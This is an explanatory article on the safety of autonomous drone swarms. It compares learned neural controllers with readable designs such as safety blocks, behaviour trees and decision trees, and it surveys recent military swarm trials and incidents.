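# Safety of autonomous drone swarms and the use of readable control policies

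## What controls a drone swarm, and what can go wrong?

An uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft that flies with nobody on board. A drone swarm is a team of drones that coordinate mainly by sensing their surroundings and exchanging messages, without a pilot for each one. The term implies that they coordinate over a shared network toward a particular objective, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). Several drones flying at once are therefore not necessarily a swarm. Researchers and companies have proposed swarms for search and rescue and parcel delivery, while armed forces want them for reconnaissance, air defence and attack.

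People set a drone swarm's task and limits, and onboard software makes most of the other decisions, many times a second. Programmers can write that software as explicit rules, but increasingly they train it instead. Training usually produces a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that nobody can check simply by reading it. Some engineers have therefore designed controllers that people can read, reasoning that a person who can follow a decision can also spot a dangerous one before the drones fly. That is plausible for a single drone but more complicated for a swarm, because a person would be reading the rules for one drone, when what matters is how the whole group behaves.

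### Central and decentralised control

Under central control, one computer runs the whole team. It either collects every drone's position, works out a path for each and sends the paths back by radio, or computes all the paths before take-off, as light-show operators commonly do. Having the plan in one place makes it easy to inspect, but the team depends on that one computer and often on its radio links. Under decentralised control, each drone carries its own controller, meaning all of its decision software, and acts on what it can sense and hear nearby. Losing one drone then weakens the team but need not stop it. The Pentagon wanted decentralised control for this reason when it invited companies to join Swarm Forge, its programme for testing and fielding swarms, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026).

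Real systems often mix the two. The US military flew what officials called the first swarm on American soil to carry live explosives at Camp Blanding in Florida on 8 January 2026. DefenseScoop reported that one drone led and guided the other three, so the swarm's central point of control was itself one of the drones.

### One drone, one decision

In *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a swarm controller in simulation and then flew it on real aircraft, including eight 29-gram quadrotors that had to squeeze through a series of gates indoors.

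Each of the eight drones begins its cycle by measuring its own position and speed, and the distance to obstacles in each of several sectors around it. It also takes in a command that sets the current task, as well as the positions and movements of teammates within a fixed radius, which in many swarms arrive by radio. These inputs make up the drone's observation. The policy is the rule that maps an observation to the next action, typically a velocity or acceleration command. An autopilot converts the command into motor speeds, the drone moves, and the cycle starts again.

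In simulation, the policy took 1 to 10 milliseconds to compute an action, whether the team had 10 drones or 100, because each drone's calculation includes only its neighbours. The real quadrotors reached 2 metres per second on the straight stretches of a racing course, and at that speed a drone travels at most 2 centimetres while the policy computes an action.

A control policy can be a single written rule, such as "if a teammate comes closer than half a metre, move away from it." Such a policy is readable because anyone can trace what it will do with a given observation. A neural network passes the same observation through layers of multiplication and addition that use thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and no single weight stands for a rule like "keep clear of the wall." As a compromise, designers sometimes split the controller into blocks with understandable signals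 between them, even if one block is a neural network.

### How a swarm learns its policy

The usual way to train such a network is reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. What it maximises is the expected value of the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The designer writes the reward and the training procedure finds the behaviour. Nothing in the sum refers to what the designer meant.

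Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several policies together. This is harder than training one because each drone's surroundings include teammates that are also learning, so a manoeuvre that worked early in training may cause a collision after the others change their behaviour. Learning by trial and error also involves a very large number of failures, so engineers train in simulation, where a crash does no damage, and accept the risk that real air, sensors and radios will differ from simulated ones (the sim-to-real gap).

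Many designers also share parameters across the team, so that every drone runs a copy of one network and the experience of all the drones updates a single set of weights. This speeds up learning and lets the team grow without a new network for each member, but it also means that any flaw in the network is present in every drone.

The reward that Zhou and colleagues used shows how a designer can express a team's aims as numbers. They assign every arrangement X of the swarm an energy H(X), which is the sum of terms for individual drones and terms for pairs of drones. The individual terms relate a drone to its environment, such as its distance from the goal or from an obstacle. The pair terms measure, for instance, whether two drones are too close together or flying in different directions. The reward is R = −H(X), so lower energy gives a higher reward. The designers change the mission by reweighting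 the terms. They trained a separate specialist policy for each kind of behaviour, then added a small network that blends the specialists according to the task command and the drone's observation.

H(X) describes the entire swarm, but no drone can see all of it. Each policy therefore trains on an approximation that uses only a drone and its neighbours.

### Why the group can surprise the designer of the rule

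Suppose a drone has to pass between two posts. Its goal pulls it forward with a strength of 1, and each post pushes it away. The sideways parts of the two pushes cancel, but each push also has a backward part, which reaches 0.5 at some point in front of the gap. There the forces sum to zero and the drone hovers in place. A teammate arriving behind it keeps its prescribed distance and stops too, and soon the whole team is stuck. Engineers call this trap a local minimum. It can occur even when every rule is sensible and the drones follow them all, so a reader who checked the rules one at a time could easily miss it.

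Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with 10 to 100 drones and 10 to 50 obstacles. As the number of obstacles grew, the success rate of one rule-based controller fell below 0.10, which they consider consistent with conflicting repulsion. Two controllers that solve an optimisation problem in flight stayed safe in open space but did worse among many obstacles, where the problem often had no solution. The learned policy succeeded at a rate of 0.96 to 1.00. However, the researchers invented the learned policy themselves, rule-based controllers usually need tuning for each setting, and ten random starts per condition are too few to reveal rare failures. Even so, the result suggests that a readable controller is not necessarily safe, since the one that did worst follows explicit rules.

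Learned policies can also cause errors in a swarm's formation. When 16 drones running the learned policy formed letters in the air, they settled close to the best available arrangement for S and U but kept a small error in the Y. Zhou and colleagues say this is probably because drones that react only to their neighbours have trouble positioning themselves at the junction where the strokes meet. A similar mismatch between local rules and the shape of a space could matter much more near a crowd.

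Some buyers want this kind of unscripted group behaviour. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's wish list for Swarm Forge included "adaptive and emergent behaviors based on environmental feedback". Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that no individual rule specifies. The list also included software that can adjust its confidence thresholds for recognising objects during a mission. If a threshold changes in flight, the value in use when something goes wrong may not be the one that testers examined.

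### How much autonomy was in use by late 2026

Systems called "autonomous" differ widely in which decisions they leave to people. In the least autonomous, a person picks each target and the drones fly the last stretch. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an August report by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, describes a demonstration by the American drone software maker Auterion on a farm in Maryland. An operator marked five points on a camera image of a tank and pressed one button, and five drones carrying chalk instead of explosives flew the remaining 200 metres by themselves.

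The Florida trial in January followed the same division of labour, according to Auterion (2026), which supplied the system. The company says the operator assigned objectives and authorised the strikes, while software handled navigation, formation and the final approach. When DefenseScoop asked a defence official about the role of AI in the trial, the official did not specify whether the drones had used any.

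Elsewhere, software also divides the work among the drones, within a plan that people have made. In September, Lockheed Martin (2026) reported flying a defensive swarm at a US Army exercise. Radar detected an approaching group of drones, and the software launched the defenders, computed a blocking formation, assigned the tasks and reshaped the barrier as the intruders split up or accelerated. An operator still had to switch the swarm into the mode for intercepting individual aircraft. Much larger aircraft used this approach in November, when Collaborative Combat Aircraft flew in formation and practised air-combat tactics under software from the company Shield AI (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). These are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force intends to fly alongside crewed fighters. Ukraine already uses task-sharing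 in combat. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes small squads of armed drones that determine among themselves which attacks first and when.

The furthest step is software that selects the target within an area people have drawn. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, described a Swedish test in January 2026 in which a small drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped its charge on it. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Amir's article, people set the parameters, started the run and kept a pilot on standby, who was never needed.

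A lethal case followed in July, when a drone hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) cites Ukrainian officials and drone experts who said Russian operators had sent the drone toward a particular petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and left its software to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Investigators based their conclusion on the code they recovered and on the wreckage, which held a small commercial computer and no antenna. There may have been earlier uses. In *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (New Scientist, 2026), a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test from about 2024 in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area.

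The Swedish and Zaporizhzhia cases each involved a single drone choosing its target. Swarms that choose their own targets and work together appear mainly in trials, where a person usually keeps a veto. In the Swarm Forge tests, software may find and attack a target, but a human commander confirms the choice, a defence official told Bloomberg, according to InternetUA. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said his company's drones have the same check, but that the technology could already run the whole process without it. The veto therefore depends on policy and law, and a government could remove it without any new technology.

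Military trials still use far fewer drones than the 100 in some simulations. The Pentagon set a minimum of four aircraft for its June tests, and Janes reported Auterion swarms of 20 drones in Hawaii in November 2025 and 10 in Munich a month later.

### Accidents, near misses and hazards

On 21 December 2024, several drones fell during a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. Light-show drones follow planned paths, so the accident shows the risk of flying many aircraft near people but has little to do with learned policies.

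In the Swarm Forge tests of June 2026, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking civilians' white Chevrolet pickups outside the designated operating area, and the commanders refused. According to InternetUA, the defence official who described the episode to Bloomberg thought the software had fallen back on an older pattern, having once learned to identify white Toyota Hilux trucks in a desert. If that is right, the software misidentified the pickups, and a readable rule such as "propose only military vehicles" would not have caught the error, because it relies on the classifier's label. A readable and correctly enforced rule against proposing targets outside the operating area would have excluded the pickups however the classifier labelled them.

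The hazards that designers and testers have to guard against overlap, and one event can involve several.

- Collision between teammates. In Zhou and colleagues' gate trial the real quadrotors stayed further apart than the 5 centimetres that counted as a collision. When they raced, the smallest gaps shrank almost to that limit.
- Harm to friendly forces or bystanders. Recognition software needs thousands of example images before it can reliably separate friend from enemy, according to British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), an account of a trial with American and Australian troops.
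- Leaving the permitted area, or acting on something outside it. People can set the boundary in advance, but it protects no one unless the software holds it in a precise form and the drone knows where it is.
- Lost links. Jamming is routine in the war in Ukraine, and hills or buildings can also block a signal. Lockheed Martin reported that its defensive barrier kept working after two drones briefly lost their connection, without giving the size of the swarm or the length of the outage.
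- Faults that spread through the team. A drone that simply drops out is the easy case. When Zhou and colleagues removed two of eight drones from a search, the others still covered 98.2 per cent of the area, and after the loss of a whole subgroup the rest reached 91.1 per cent. A drone that stays in the air and broadcasts a wrong position is more dangerous, since its neighbours will steer by the error and may push their own neighbours off course. With shared parameters, the same unusual input can also trigger the same mistake in many aircraft at once.
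- A reward met in an unwanted way. Suppose a designer subtracts one point for every second until arrival and ten points for a crash that ends the flight. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, a policy then scores better by crashing at once than by flying any route longer than ten seconds. Measurements can mislead in the same manner: the rule-based controller that failed in clutter in Zhou and colleagues' simulations had a small average tracking distance, normally a sign of accurate flight, because its runs ended early in collisions.

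## What makes a controller decipherable?

A structured controller is split into blocks with readable signals between them, but it can still contain a neural network. Fan, Theodorou and Reeder took this approach in *Model-Based Stochastic Search for Large Scale Optimization of Multi-Agent UAV Swarms* (2018), which simulated battles involving teams of up to 50 aircraft. They called the result a "decipherable policy architecture which allows for safety considerations". Whether it is decipherable depends on which parts a person needs to read.

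### From 102 numbers to a rudder movement

Each aircraft carries a structured controller with three blocks. A neural network chooses a direction, a safety block can replace that direction, and a third block moves the control surfaces.

The network takes in 102 numbers at a time. Fifty describe the five nearest teammates, which share their own measurements over a local link. Another 35 give the relative position, distance and relative velocity of the five nearest enemies. Eight give the directions and distances of the two bases, and the last nine describe the aircraft itself. All of this passes through layers of 200, 200 and 50 units. Each unit has a weight for every number it receives and one more adjustable number, its bias. The last step produces three numbers, which give a direction relative to the aircraft. The count of weights and biases, layer by layer, is

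(102 × 200 + 200) + (200 × 200 + 200) + (200 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 3 + 3) = 71,003

Every aircraft on a team uses the same 71,003 values.

The safety block checks whether the chosen direction would take the aircraft into a neighbour or the ground. If so, it substitutes an avoidance heading; otherwise, it leaves the direction unchanged. People wrote this logic, so others can check it without knowing the network's weights.

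The third block is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool of control engineering that involves no machine learning. It takes the difference e(t) between the heading the aircraft should have and the one it has, and computes a correction:

u(t) = K₁e(t) + K₂∫e(t)dt + K₃ de(t)/dt

The first term makes a larger correction when the error is larger. The second adds up past errors, so if a steady crosswind keeps the nose slightly off course, the correction grows until the nose is back on course. The third depends on how fast the error is changing and reduces the correction before the aircraft overshoots. An engineer tunes the three constants, and the output sets the thrust, ailerons, elevator and rudder.

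### Training through a switch

Fan and colleagues trained the network with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a policy and moves towards the changes that score well. In each round the program makes 300 copies of the current parameters θ, adds a different set of small random changes σε to each copy and runs a whole simulated battle with it. It then ranks the copies by score and updates the parameters. In its basic form the update is

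θ_new = θ + (α / Nσ)(s₁ε₁ + s₂ε₂ + … + s_Nε_N)

where N is 300, α sets the size of the step, and sᵢ is a number that depends on the rank of copy i. Each battle lasted 200 simulated seconds, and training took two days on a machine running 244 threads in parallel.

Evolution strategies suit this controller because its safety block is a switch. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which uses calculus to trace how a small change in each weight would change the output, so it requires a smooth calculation. The heading jumps from one value to another when the safety block takes over, and small changes to the weights have no effect on the flight while the override lasts. Backpropagation through the block would therefore give no guidance. Evolution strategies need only the score at the end of the battle, so the designer can include any kind of block in the controller.

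A programmer can also avoid the problem by treating the safety block as part of the simulated world, so that the training algorithm has to differentiate only the network. Rivière, Hönig and colleagues (2020), in *GLAS*, instead built a differentiable safety module and trained it together with the network, using examples from a central planner. In simulation, their controller had a 20 per cent higher success rate than a common hand-written method of collision avoidance. They also ran it in real time on the small processors of an aerial swarm, which shows that a neural network behind a safety block can work on real aircraft.

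### What the scores leave open

Fan and colleagues tested their aircraft only in simulation, and they report battle scores and descriptions of what the aircraft did. Evolution strategies scored well above an older search method when 50 aircraft attacked a defended base, and two teams that trained against each other ended in a stalemate. Neither result shows how much the safety block contributed. The researchers say it focuses training on tactics rather than obvious mistakes, which is plausible, but they did not train a version without it or report how often teammates collided.

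This omission matters more because the reward does not directly penalise the loss of a friendly aircraft. It gives 10 points for each enemy aircraft destroyed and 50 for each collision with the enemy base, and subtracts a tiny amount for the distance remaining at the end. The safety block is therefore the only component designed to keep teammates apart. Some trained aircraft flew into the base on purpose, so the block must have allowed those collisions. Fan and colleagues released their code, but they do not explain how close a neighbour has to be before the block acts or how it chooses an avoidance heading, both of which a safety inspector would want to know.

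Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, ran the missing comparison on simpler tasks, balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft. They trained 880 policies, some with a safety override and some without, then tested them with the override on and off. In a two-dimensional docking task, one group trained with an override succeeded in 92 per cent of runs with it on but only 34 per cent with it off, because the policies had come to depend on it. The pendulum policies, however, did equally well either way, and a penalty for triggering the override made dependence less likely. If the swarm network had come to depend on its safety block in the same way, its headings would be safe only while the block worked, and the problem would not show up in the battle scores.

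In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the safety override and its penalty worsened results on pendulum, cart-pole and quadrotor tasks. On the quadrotor, a measure of how far the aircraft strayed from its target state rose from 2.33 to 6.99. An override can therefore help during training but still hide a weakness in the network, so testers need results both with and without it.

### Readable interfaces, rules and explanations

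The word "interpretable" had no agreed technical meaning when Lipton tried to define it in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a model without necessarily revealing how it works. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or the training algorithm. Researchers still sort models this way, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

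A model is transparent as a whole if a person can work through its entire calculation in a reasonable time, a property Lipton calls simulatability. The swarm network is far from simulatable. Someone doing one multiplication per second would need nearly 20 hours to reproduce a single heading, while the simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a second.

The second property, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The controller meets this requirement better than the first, but only in part. Its 102 inputs are named, and the heading, safety logic and PID constants have intuitive meanings, but the 450 units in the network's hidden layers do not. Fan and colleagues' controller is therefore an unreadable policy with readable interfaces around it. An observer can see that the network output a left turn and that the safety block cancelled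 it, but not why the network chose that turn.

For the training algorithm, transparency means understanding what training will converge to. Fan and colleagues showed that evolution strategies are a special case of a family of search methods with known convergence properties. However, the theorem they cite assumes that the number of simulations per round grows during training, and in their experiments it stayed at 300. Even where the theorem applies, the search may converge to a policy that is only locally optimal for the reward, which contains no direct penalty for losing aircraft.

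Readable rules go further than readable interfaces because the decision itself consists of statements a person can follow, as in a small decision tree or a set of fuzzy rules. However, Lipton points out that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Counts of "interpretable" designs also need caution. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works whose policies are understandable by their form. The largest group is 20 works on hierarchical policies, in which a high-level policy chooses among low-level ones. Only 12 of those 20 focus on making the policy interpretable, because researchers originally developed hierarchies to improve performance.

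A post-hoc explanation leaves the network unchanged and adds a separate account of its decisions. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which one model chose the actions and another produced sentences explaining the strategy. The second model had learned from human players' explanations, so its sentences could sound right without describing how the first model chose its actions.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on explanations of black box models. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, there would be no need for the original. Any useful simplification must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model on the available data can give the wrong reasons. Suppose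 that in every training flight the drones near the boundary, and only those, had low batteries. The explanation "the drone turns back when its battery is low" would fit all the data, even if the network responded only to position. The mistake would become visible when a drone with a low battery kept flying in the middle of the area. Rudin adds that anyone investigating a fault then has to troubleshoot both the original model and the explanation.

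Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, arguing that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful quantities. In work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results led to larger improvements because it exposed errors in the data. The inputs to the swarm network are also meaningful quantities. But Rudin's examples are predictions about people and equipment, where one answer does not immediately change the next input, whereas a swarm policy changes what every nearby drone will observe a moment later. The argument therefore gives engineers a reason to try a simple policy first, but no reason to expect that it will perform as well as a network.

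### The case for readable blocks

Faults are easier to locate when a controller has readable signals between its blocks. Suppose two aircraft collide, and the flight log contains the network's heading, the heading after the safety block and the movements of the control surfaces. If the network steered towards the teammate and the safety block left the heading unchanged, investigators should check the block or the position data it received. If the block commanded a turn but the aircraft turned too late, the fault is likely in the PID constants or the warning distance. With a single network running from sensors to motors, the log would show only the sensor inputs and motor commands.

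Readable blocks also let engineers trace safety requirements to specific parts of a controller. In ordinary aircraft engineering, a designer breaks each requirement for the aircraft into requirements for systems and components, and can trace every component back to the requirement it serves. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in 2024 by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that learning removes this traceability, since nobody can trace thousands of weights to a requirement. With a structured controller, engineers can trace "keep clear of teammates" to the safety block and "hold the commanded heading" to the PID controller, but whatever is left to the network is still untraceable.

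Engineers may also have less to prove. If an engineer can show that the safety block produces a safe heading whatever three numbers it receives, the proof can ignore the 71,003 parameters and still holds after the network is retrained. But the proof has to cover the whole team, because a block that works for one aircraft among passive obstacles may fail when two aircraft dodge in the same direction. The block also relies on accurate positions and on aircraft that can turn in time.

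Another advantage Fan and colleagues expected was that engineers could change the aircraft without retraining the network. Because the network outputs a heading rather than motor commands, they describe it as invariant to the low-level controller and the aircraft's dynamics. This claim is too strong, because an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second that takes two seconds longer to turn will travel another 40 metres before completing the turn. A heading that was sensible for the old aircraft may therefore be dangerous for the new one.

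Experiments with single drones also suggest that a high-level command is not always the best interface. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) compares policies that issue different levels of command. High-level commands made it easier to move from simulation to real aircraft but limited agility. Policies that set the total thrust and rotation rates coped better with changed dynamics and could still fly agile manoeuvres. In *AirGym* (2025), the best type of command varied between five tasks, although thrust and rotation rates worked well in all of them. *RAPTOR* (2025) used no intermediate command. Its single network controlled a range of real quadrotors directly and adapted to each without retraining. Being able to swap airframes is therefore a weaker reason to use readable blocks than finding faults or reducing how much must be proved.

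### The case for tests and monitors instead

Some researchers doubt that anyone needs to understand a controller if its behaviour is safe. Lipton argues that if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted without being interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing the computations inside neural networks, raises the same question about AI safety in general. Developers might not need such research if they could guarantee safety by other means, but researchers have not agreed on whether that will be possible.

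For aircraft, the other means are mainly tests and monitors. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing as one response to the broken links between requirements and design. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes how a monitor can also treat the network as a black box, using separate sensors to work out what the system is doing and checking that against safety rules. Designers are then free to use whatever policy flies best. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a learned policy flew best, while an explicit rule-based controller failed among obstacles.

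DO-178C, the main standard for commercial aviation software, does not accept testing as sufficient by itself, because tests cannot show that errors are absent. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives this as a reason to examine a network's internal features as well as its inputs and outputs. The target for large passenger aircraft is at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, which no flight-test programme could demonstrate. A lower standard is reasonable for small drones, so the argument is weaker for a drone light show than for an airliner.

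Monitors are limited in a different way, because someone has to write down what counts as unsafe. That works for distance, altitude and boundaries, and a monitor that enforces such limits is a readable block, much like the one in the 2018 controller. The two sides agree on this much and differ only over whether the network must be readable too. Their disagreement matters most for errors that break no simple limit. For example, a network may send a rescue drone to search the wrong valley while staying within every limit the monitor checks. Testers could find this error by trying the right case, but a readable policy might reveal it without a test.

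### A swarm with 22 contracts

The 2018 controller stops learning before it is used. More recent designs let drones continue to adapt in flight, which makes their controllers harder to read because the weights that testers examined may have changed an hour later. The FAA treats such systems as a research topic and separates them from software that stays fixed after training. Bychkov (2026), in *Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations*, tries to keep this kind of learning within limits that people can state and check.

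The lowest of the three levels runs on each drone every 10 to 50 milliseconds. It adjusts a small network by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. The middle level coordinates groups through multi-agent reinforcement learning and a graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring drones. A behaviour tree, a set of branches that the software checks in order, determines whether a drone responds to an emergency or continues its mission. The top level chooses a strategy every 1 to 10 seconds. It keeps explicit records of beliefs, goals and plans, and tests strategies in a simulation of the swarm before using them.

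Bychkov links these parts with 22 contracts, each specifying what must be true before, during and after a component's action. Five cover the planning records, three the behaviour tree, three the graph network, six the reinforcement learning, three the Hebbian learning and two the adaptation of strategy. Bychkov argues that if all 22 hold, the swarm is guaranteed, among other things, never to enter a dangerous state and never to leave a task waiting forever while a capable drone is available.

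According to Bychkov, each contract corresponds to a specific test, but he names the test for only six.

| Contract | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| BT-C1 | The behaviour tree considers safety before the mission | Inspect the tree's configuration file |
| MARL-C1 | Each update changes the coordination policy by a limited amount | Inspect one setting of the training algorithm |
| MARL-C2 | The learned policy cannot reach the safety actions | Analyse the network's interface without running it |
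| GNN-C2 | Extra resources bring steady or diminishing returns in the network's estimates | Restrict the weights so that no other result is possible |
| BT-C2 | An emergency signal interrupts the mission within one cycle | Inject a signal and time the response |
| NP-C1 | Each Hebbian step changes a drone's weights by a limited amount | Measure the size of the update |

Only BT-C1 and MARL-C1 rely on simple inspection, and BT-C1 is more convincing because the configuration file determines which branch comes first. The training setting for MARL-C1 controls "clipping", which removes the incentive for large changes to the policy but does not prevent them. An inspector who reads this setting learns what the designer intended but would still have to measure how far the policy moved.

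The safety guarantee depends on BT-C1, BT-C2, MARL-C2 and a fourth contract, NP-C2, for which Bychkov names no test. NP-C2 freezes the connections that encode collision avoidance, boundary limits and emergency return. These connections produce a fixed response only if the signals reaching them have not passed through connections that are still learning. Bychkov's earlier companion paper, *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026), has a stricter version of the contract, in which the safety output must stay the same for every dangerous input. This version is closer to what a rescue team would want but much harder to check. Both versions work only if the drone recognises the danger. If its sensors miss a cable, no emergency signal arrives, and the behaviour tree correctly continues the mission.

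NP-C1 shows how a contract can limit a network that nobody can read. In the companion paper's example, a drone's weights can change by at most 0.0001 per step, and the drone takes 100 steps between updates of the coordination policy. Bychkov assumes that the signal sent to the coordination level changes at most five times as much as the weights. The signal can then drift by at most 5 × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.05 between updates. Without the contract, the limit would be 1.05, about 21 times as large. Following this calculation doesn't require interpreting any weights, but the result depends on the assumed factor of five.

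The bounds for the whole swarm are much looser. With typical parameters, Bychkov calculates that a team of 10 drones could lose up to 47 per cent of the best achievable reward through learning. The figure falls to 25 per cent for 30 drones and 13 per cent for 100, largely because, in the formula, the achievable reward grows faster than the error. These are worst cases, and Bychkov expects actual losses to be significantly smaller. But the bounds measure lost performance rather than the chance of an accident, and they leave out message delays, jamming and false signals.

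All of this is still theoretical. The guarantees are mathematical arguments and the numbers come from assumed parameters, whereas Fan and colleagues at least ran their controller in simulation. Bychkov plans simulations that include real drone hardware within two years, and flights with 10 to 30 drones in two to five years.

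## Which controllers can be read rule by rule?

Fan and colleagues' controller and Bychkov's both leave part of the decision to a network that nobody can read. Other designers write or train the whole policy as rules, so a person can follow it from an observation to the action. Most of these policies are finite state machines, behaviour trees, decision trees or fuzzy rules. The rules combine differently in each form, which affects the mistakes a reader is likely to find.

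### State machines

A finite state machine gives a drone a short list of named states, each with its own behaviour, and a set of conditions for moving between them. A rescue drone might have the states "search", "inspect" and "return". It changes from search to inspect when its camera detects a possible survivor, and from either state to return when its battery falls below 30 per cent. The flight log is a list of states and times, so an investigator can see when the drone started to return and which condition caused it.

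A controller with five states has at most 20 transitions between different states, which a person can check one by one. But ten drones with five states each can be in 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations of states, too many for anyone to check by reading.

State machines are prone to deadlock and jitter. Deadlock occurs when, for example, two drones in front of a narrow gap each wait for the other to go first. Jitter is repeated switching between states. If a drone moves away from any teammate closer than 5 metres and resumes its search beyond 5 metres, a position error of a few centimetres will switch it back and forth around that distance. A second threshold usually cures this, for example if the drone resumes its search only beyond 7 metres. Such fixes become harder to design when a drone has to react to teammates, obstacles and opponents at once.

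Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation*, replaced the fixed conditions with a neural network. Their state machine has five states: searching, tracking an opponent, escaping, calling for help and supporting a teammate. The network takes in the positions, velocities and states of the vehicle, its teammates and its opponents, and computes a probability for each possible next state. The vehicle enters the most probable one, and a conventional planner works out how to move. During training, the reward falls when a vehicle has no way out of its state or when the transition probabilities vary too much. The researchers use this variation as a measure of jitter.

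In simulated battles with different team sizes, up to ten a side, this controller won nearly every game against opponents that used an ordinary state machine. An ordinary state machine and plain if-then rules each did worse when used in its place. The researchers then tried it on six wheeled vehicles, three on each side. In the one encounter they describe, a vehicle with the ordinary state machine switched between tracking and escaping 42 and 55 seconds in, and lost. However, a motion-capture system supplied all the positions and a central computer worked out the transitions, so the test did not show that the method works under decentralised control. Dong and colleagues also discuss simpler fixes, such as waiting times, but do not report a comparison with a state machine that uses them.

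The paper's solution makes the controller harder to read. A person can still see in the log that a vehicle changed from tracking to escaping, and a fixed diagram rules out some changes, but the reason for a particular change is now in the network's weights. Although the paper's title includes the words "rule-based", the controller is structured and has readable states but does not have a readable policy.

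### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree, like the one in Bychkov's design, sets priorities through the order of its branches. The root sends a signal, called a tick, down the tree at regular intervals, and each branch it reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running". A sequence node runs its branches from left to right and stops at the first that returns "failure" or "running". A selector node also runs them from left to right, but stops at the first that returns "success" or "running".

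Imagine a selector with these branches:

1. If the battery is below 30 per cent, fly home.
2. If a teammate is closer than 5 metres, move away.
3. Search.

While a drone with a low battery is flying home, the first branch returns "running", so the selector never reaches the second and the drone ignores its teammates. Anyone who knows how a selector works can find this fault on paper and fix it by swapping the first two branches, although a drone in a crowd might then run out of power before it gets home.

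A computer can also produce such trees by artificial evolution, which repeatedly varies and recombines the controllers that score best. Jones, Winfield and colleagues did this in *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* with a swarm of nine small wheeled robots that had to push a frisbee across an arena. Each robot simulated the whole swarm on its own processor and exchanged promising trees with the others. Some of the 20 runs produced very good controllers in less than 15 minutes. A hand-written collision-avoidance behaviour sat above the evolved part of the tree, so evolution could not remove it.

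Evolved trees tend to fill up with useless branches. Jones and colleagues wrote a program that removes branches that can never run, and checked it by confirming that the original and shortened trees produced identical logs over 60 simulated seconds. They then analysed one shortened tree and understood it well enough to engineer a significantly better version.

Readable trees have also helped on a real aircraft. In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics* (2014), researchers evolved a tree in simulation for a single 20-gram flapping-wing drone. They could identify what the drone had learned and adjust the tree by hand to narrow the gap between simulated and real flight. An engineer can change a threshold in a tree this way, but would not know which weights to change in a neural network.

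Most real swarms with evolved behaviour trees have been ground robots. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) describes a swarm of 20 wheeled robots whose trees could use only six actions and six conditions. Such a small vocabulary keeps trees readable but limits what the swarm can do. In another experiment, on tiny robots called Kilobots, researchers preferred behaviour trees because an observer could understand them.

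### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or an action. The first question might be whether the battery is below 30 per cent. If it is, the drone returns; if not, the next question might be whether a teammate is closer than 5 metres. A plain decision tree has no memory, so the drone starts again from the first question with every new observation.

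In *Towards interpretable policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning tasks*, Crespi, Custode and Iacca evolved decision trees for a simulated battle between two teams of 12 agents on an 80-by-80 grid. Each agent observes 34 named quantities, such as whether an enemy is in a neighbouring square, and has 21 possible actions. Evolution produced the questions in each tree, and reinforcement learning determined the action at the end of each path.

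The researchers repeated the whole process ten times and tested each resulting team in 100 new battles. The two best teams eliminated all their opponents in 98 per cent of battles, and seven of the ten did so in at least 91 per cent. The worst did so in 1 per cent, which brought the average down to 81 per cent. Since the opponents acted at random, even the best score is weak evidence of how the trees would do against a competent team. The researchers did not train a neural network for comparison.

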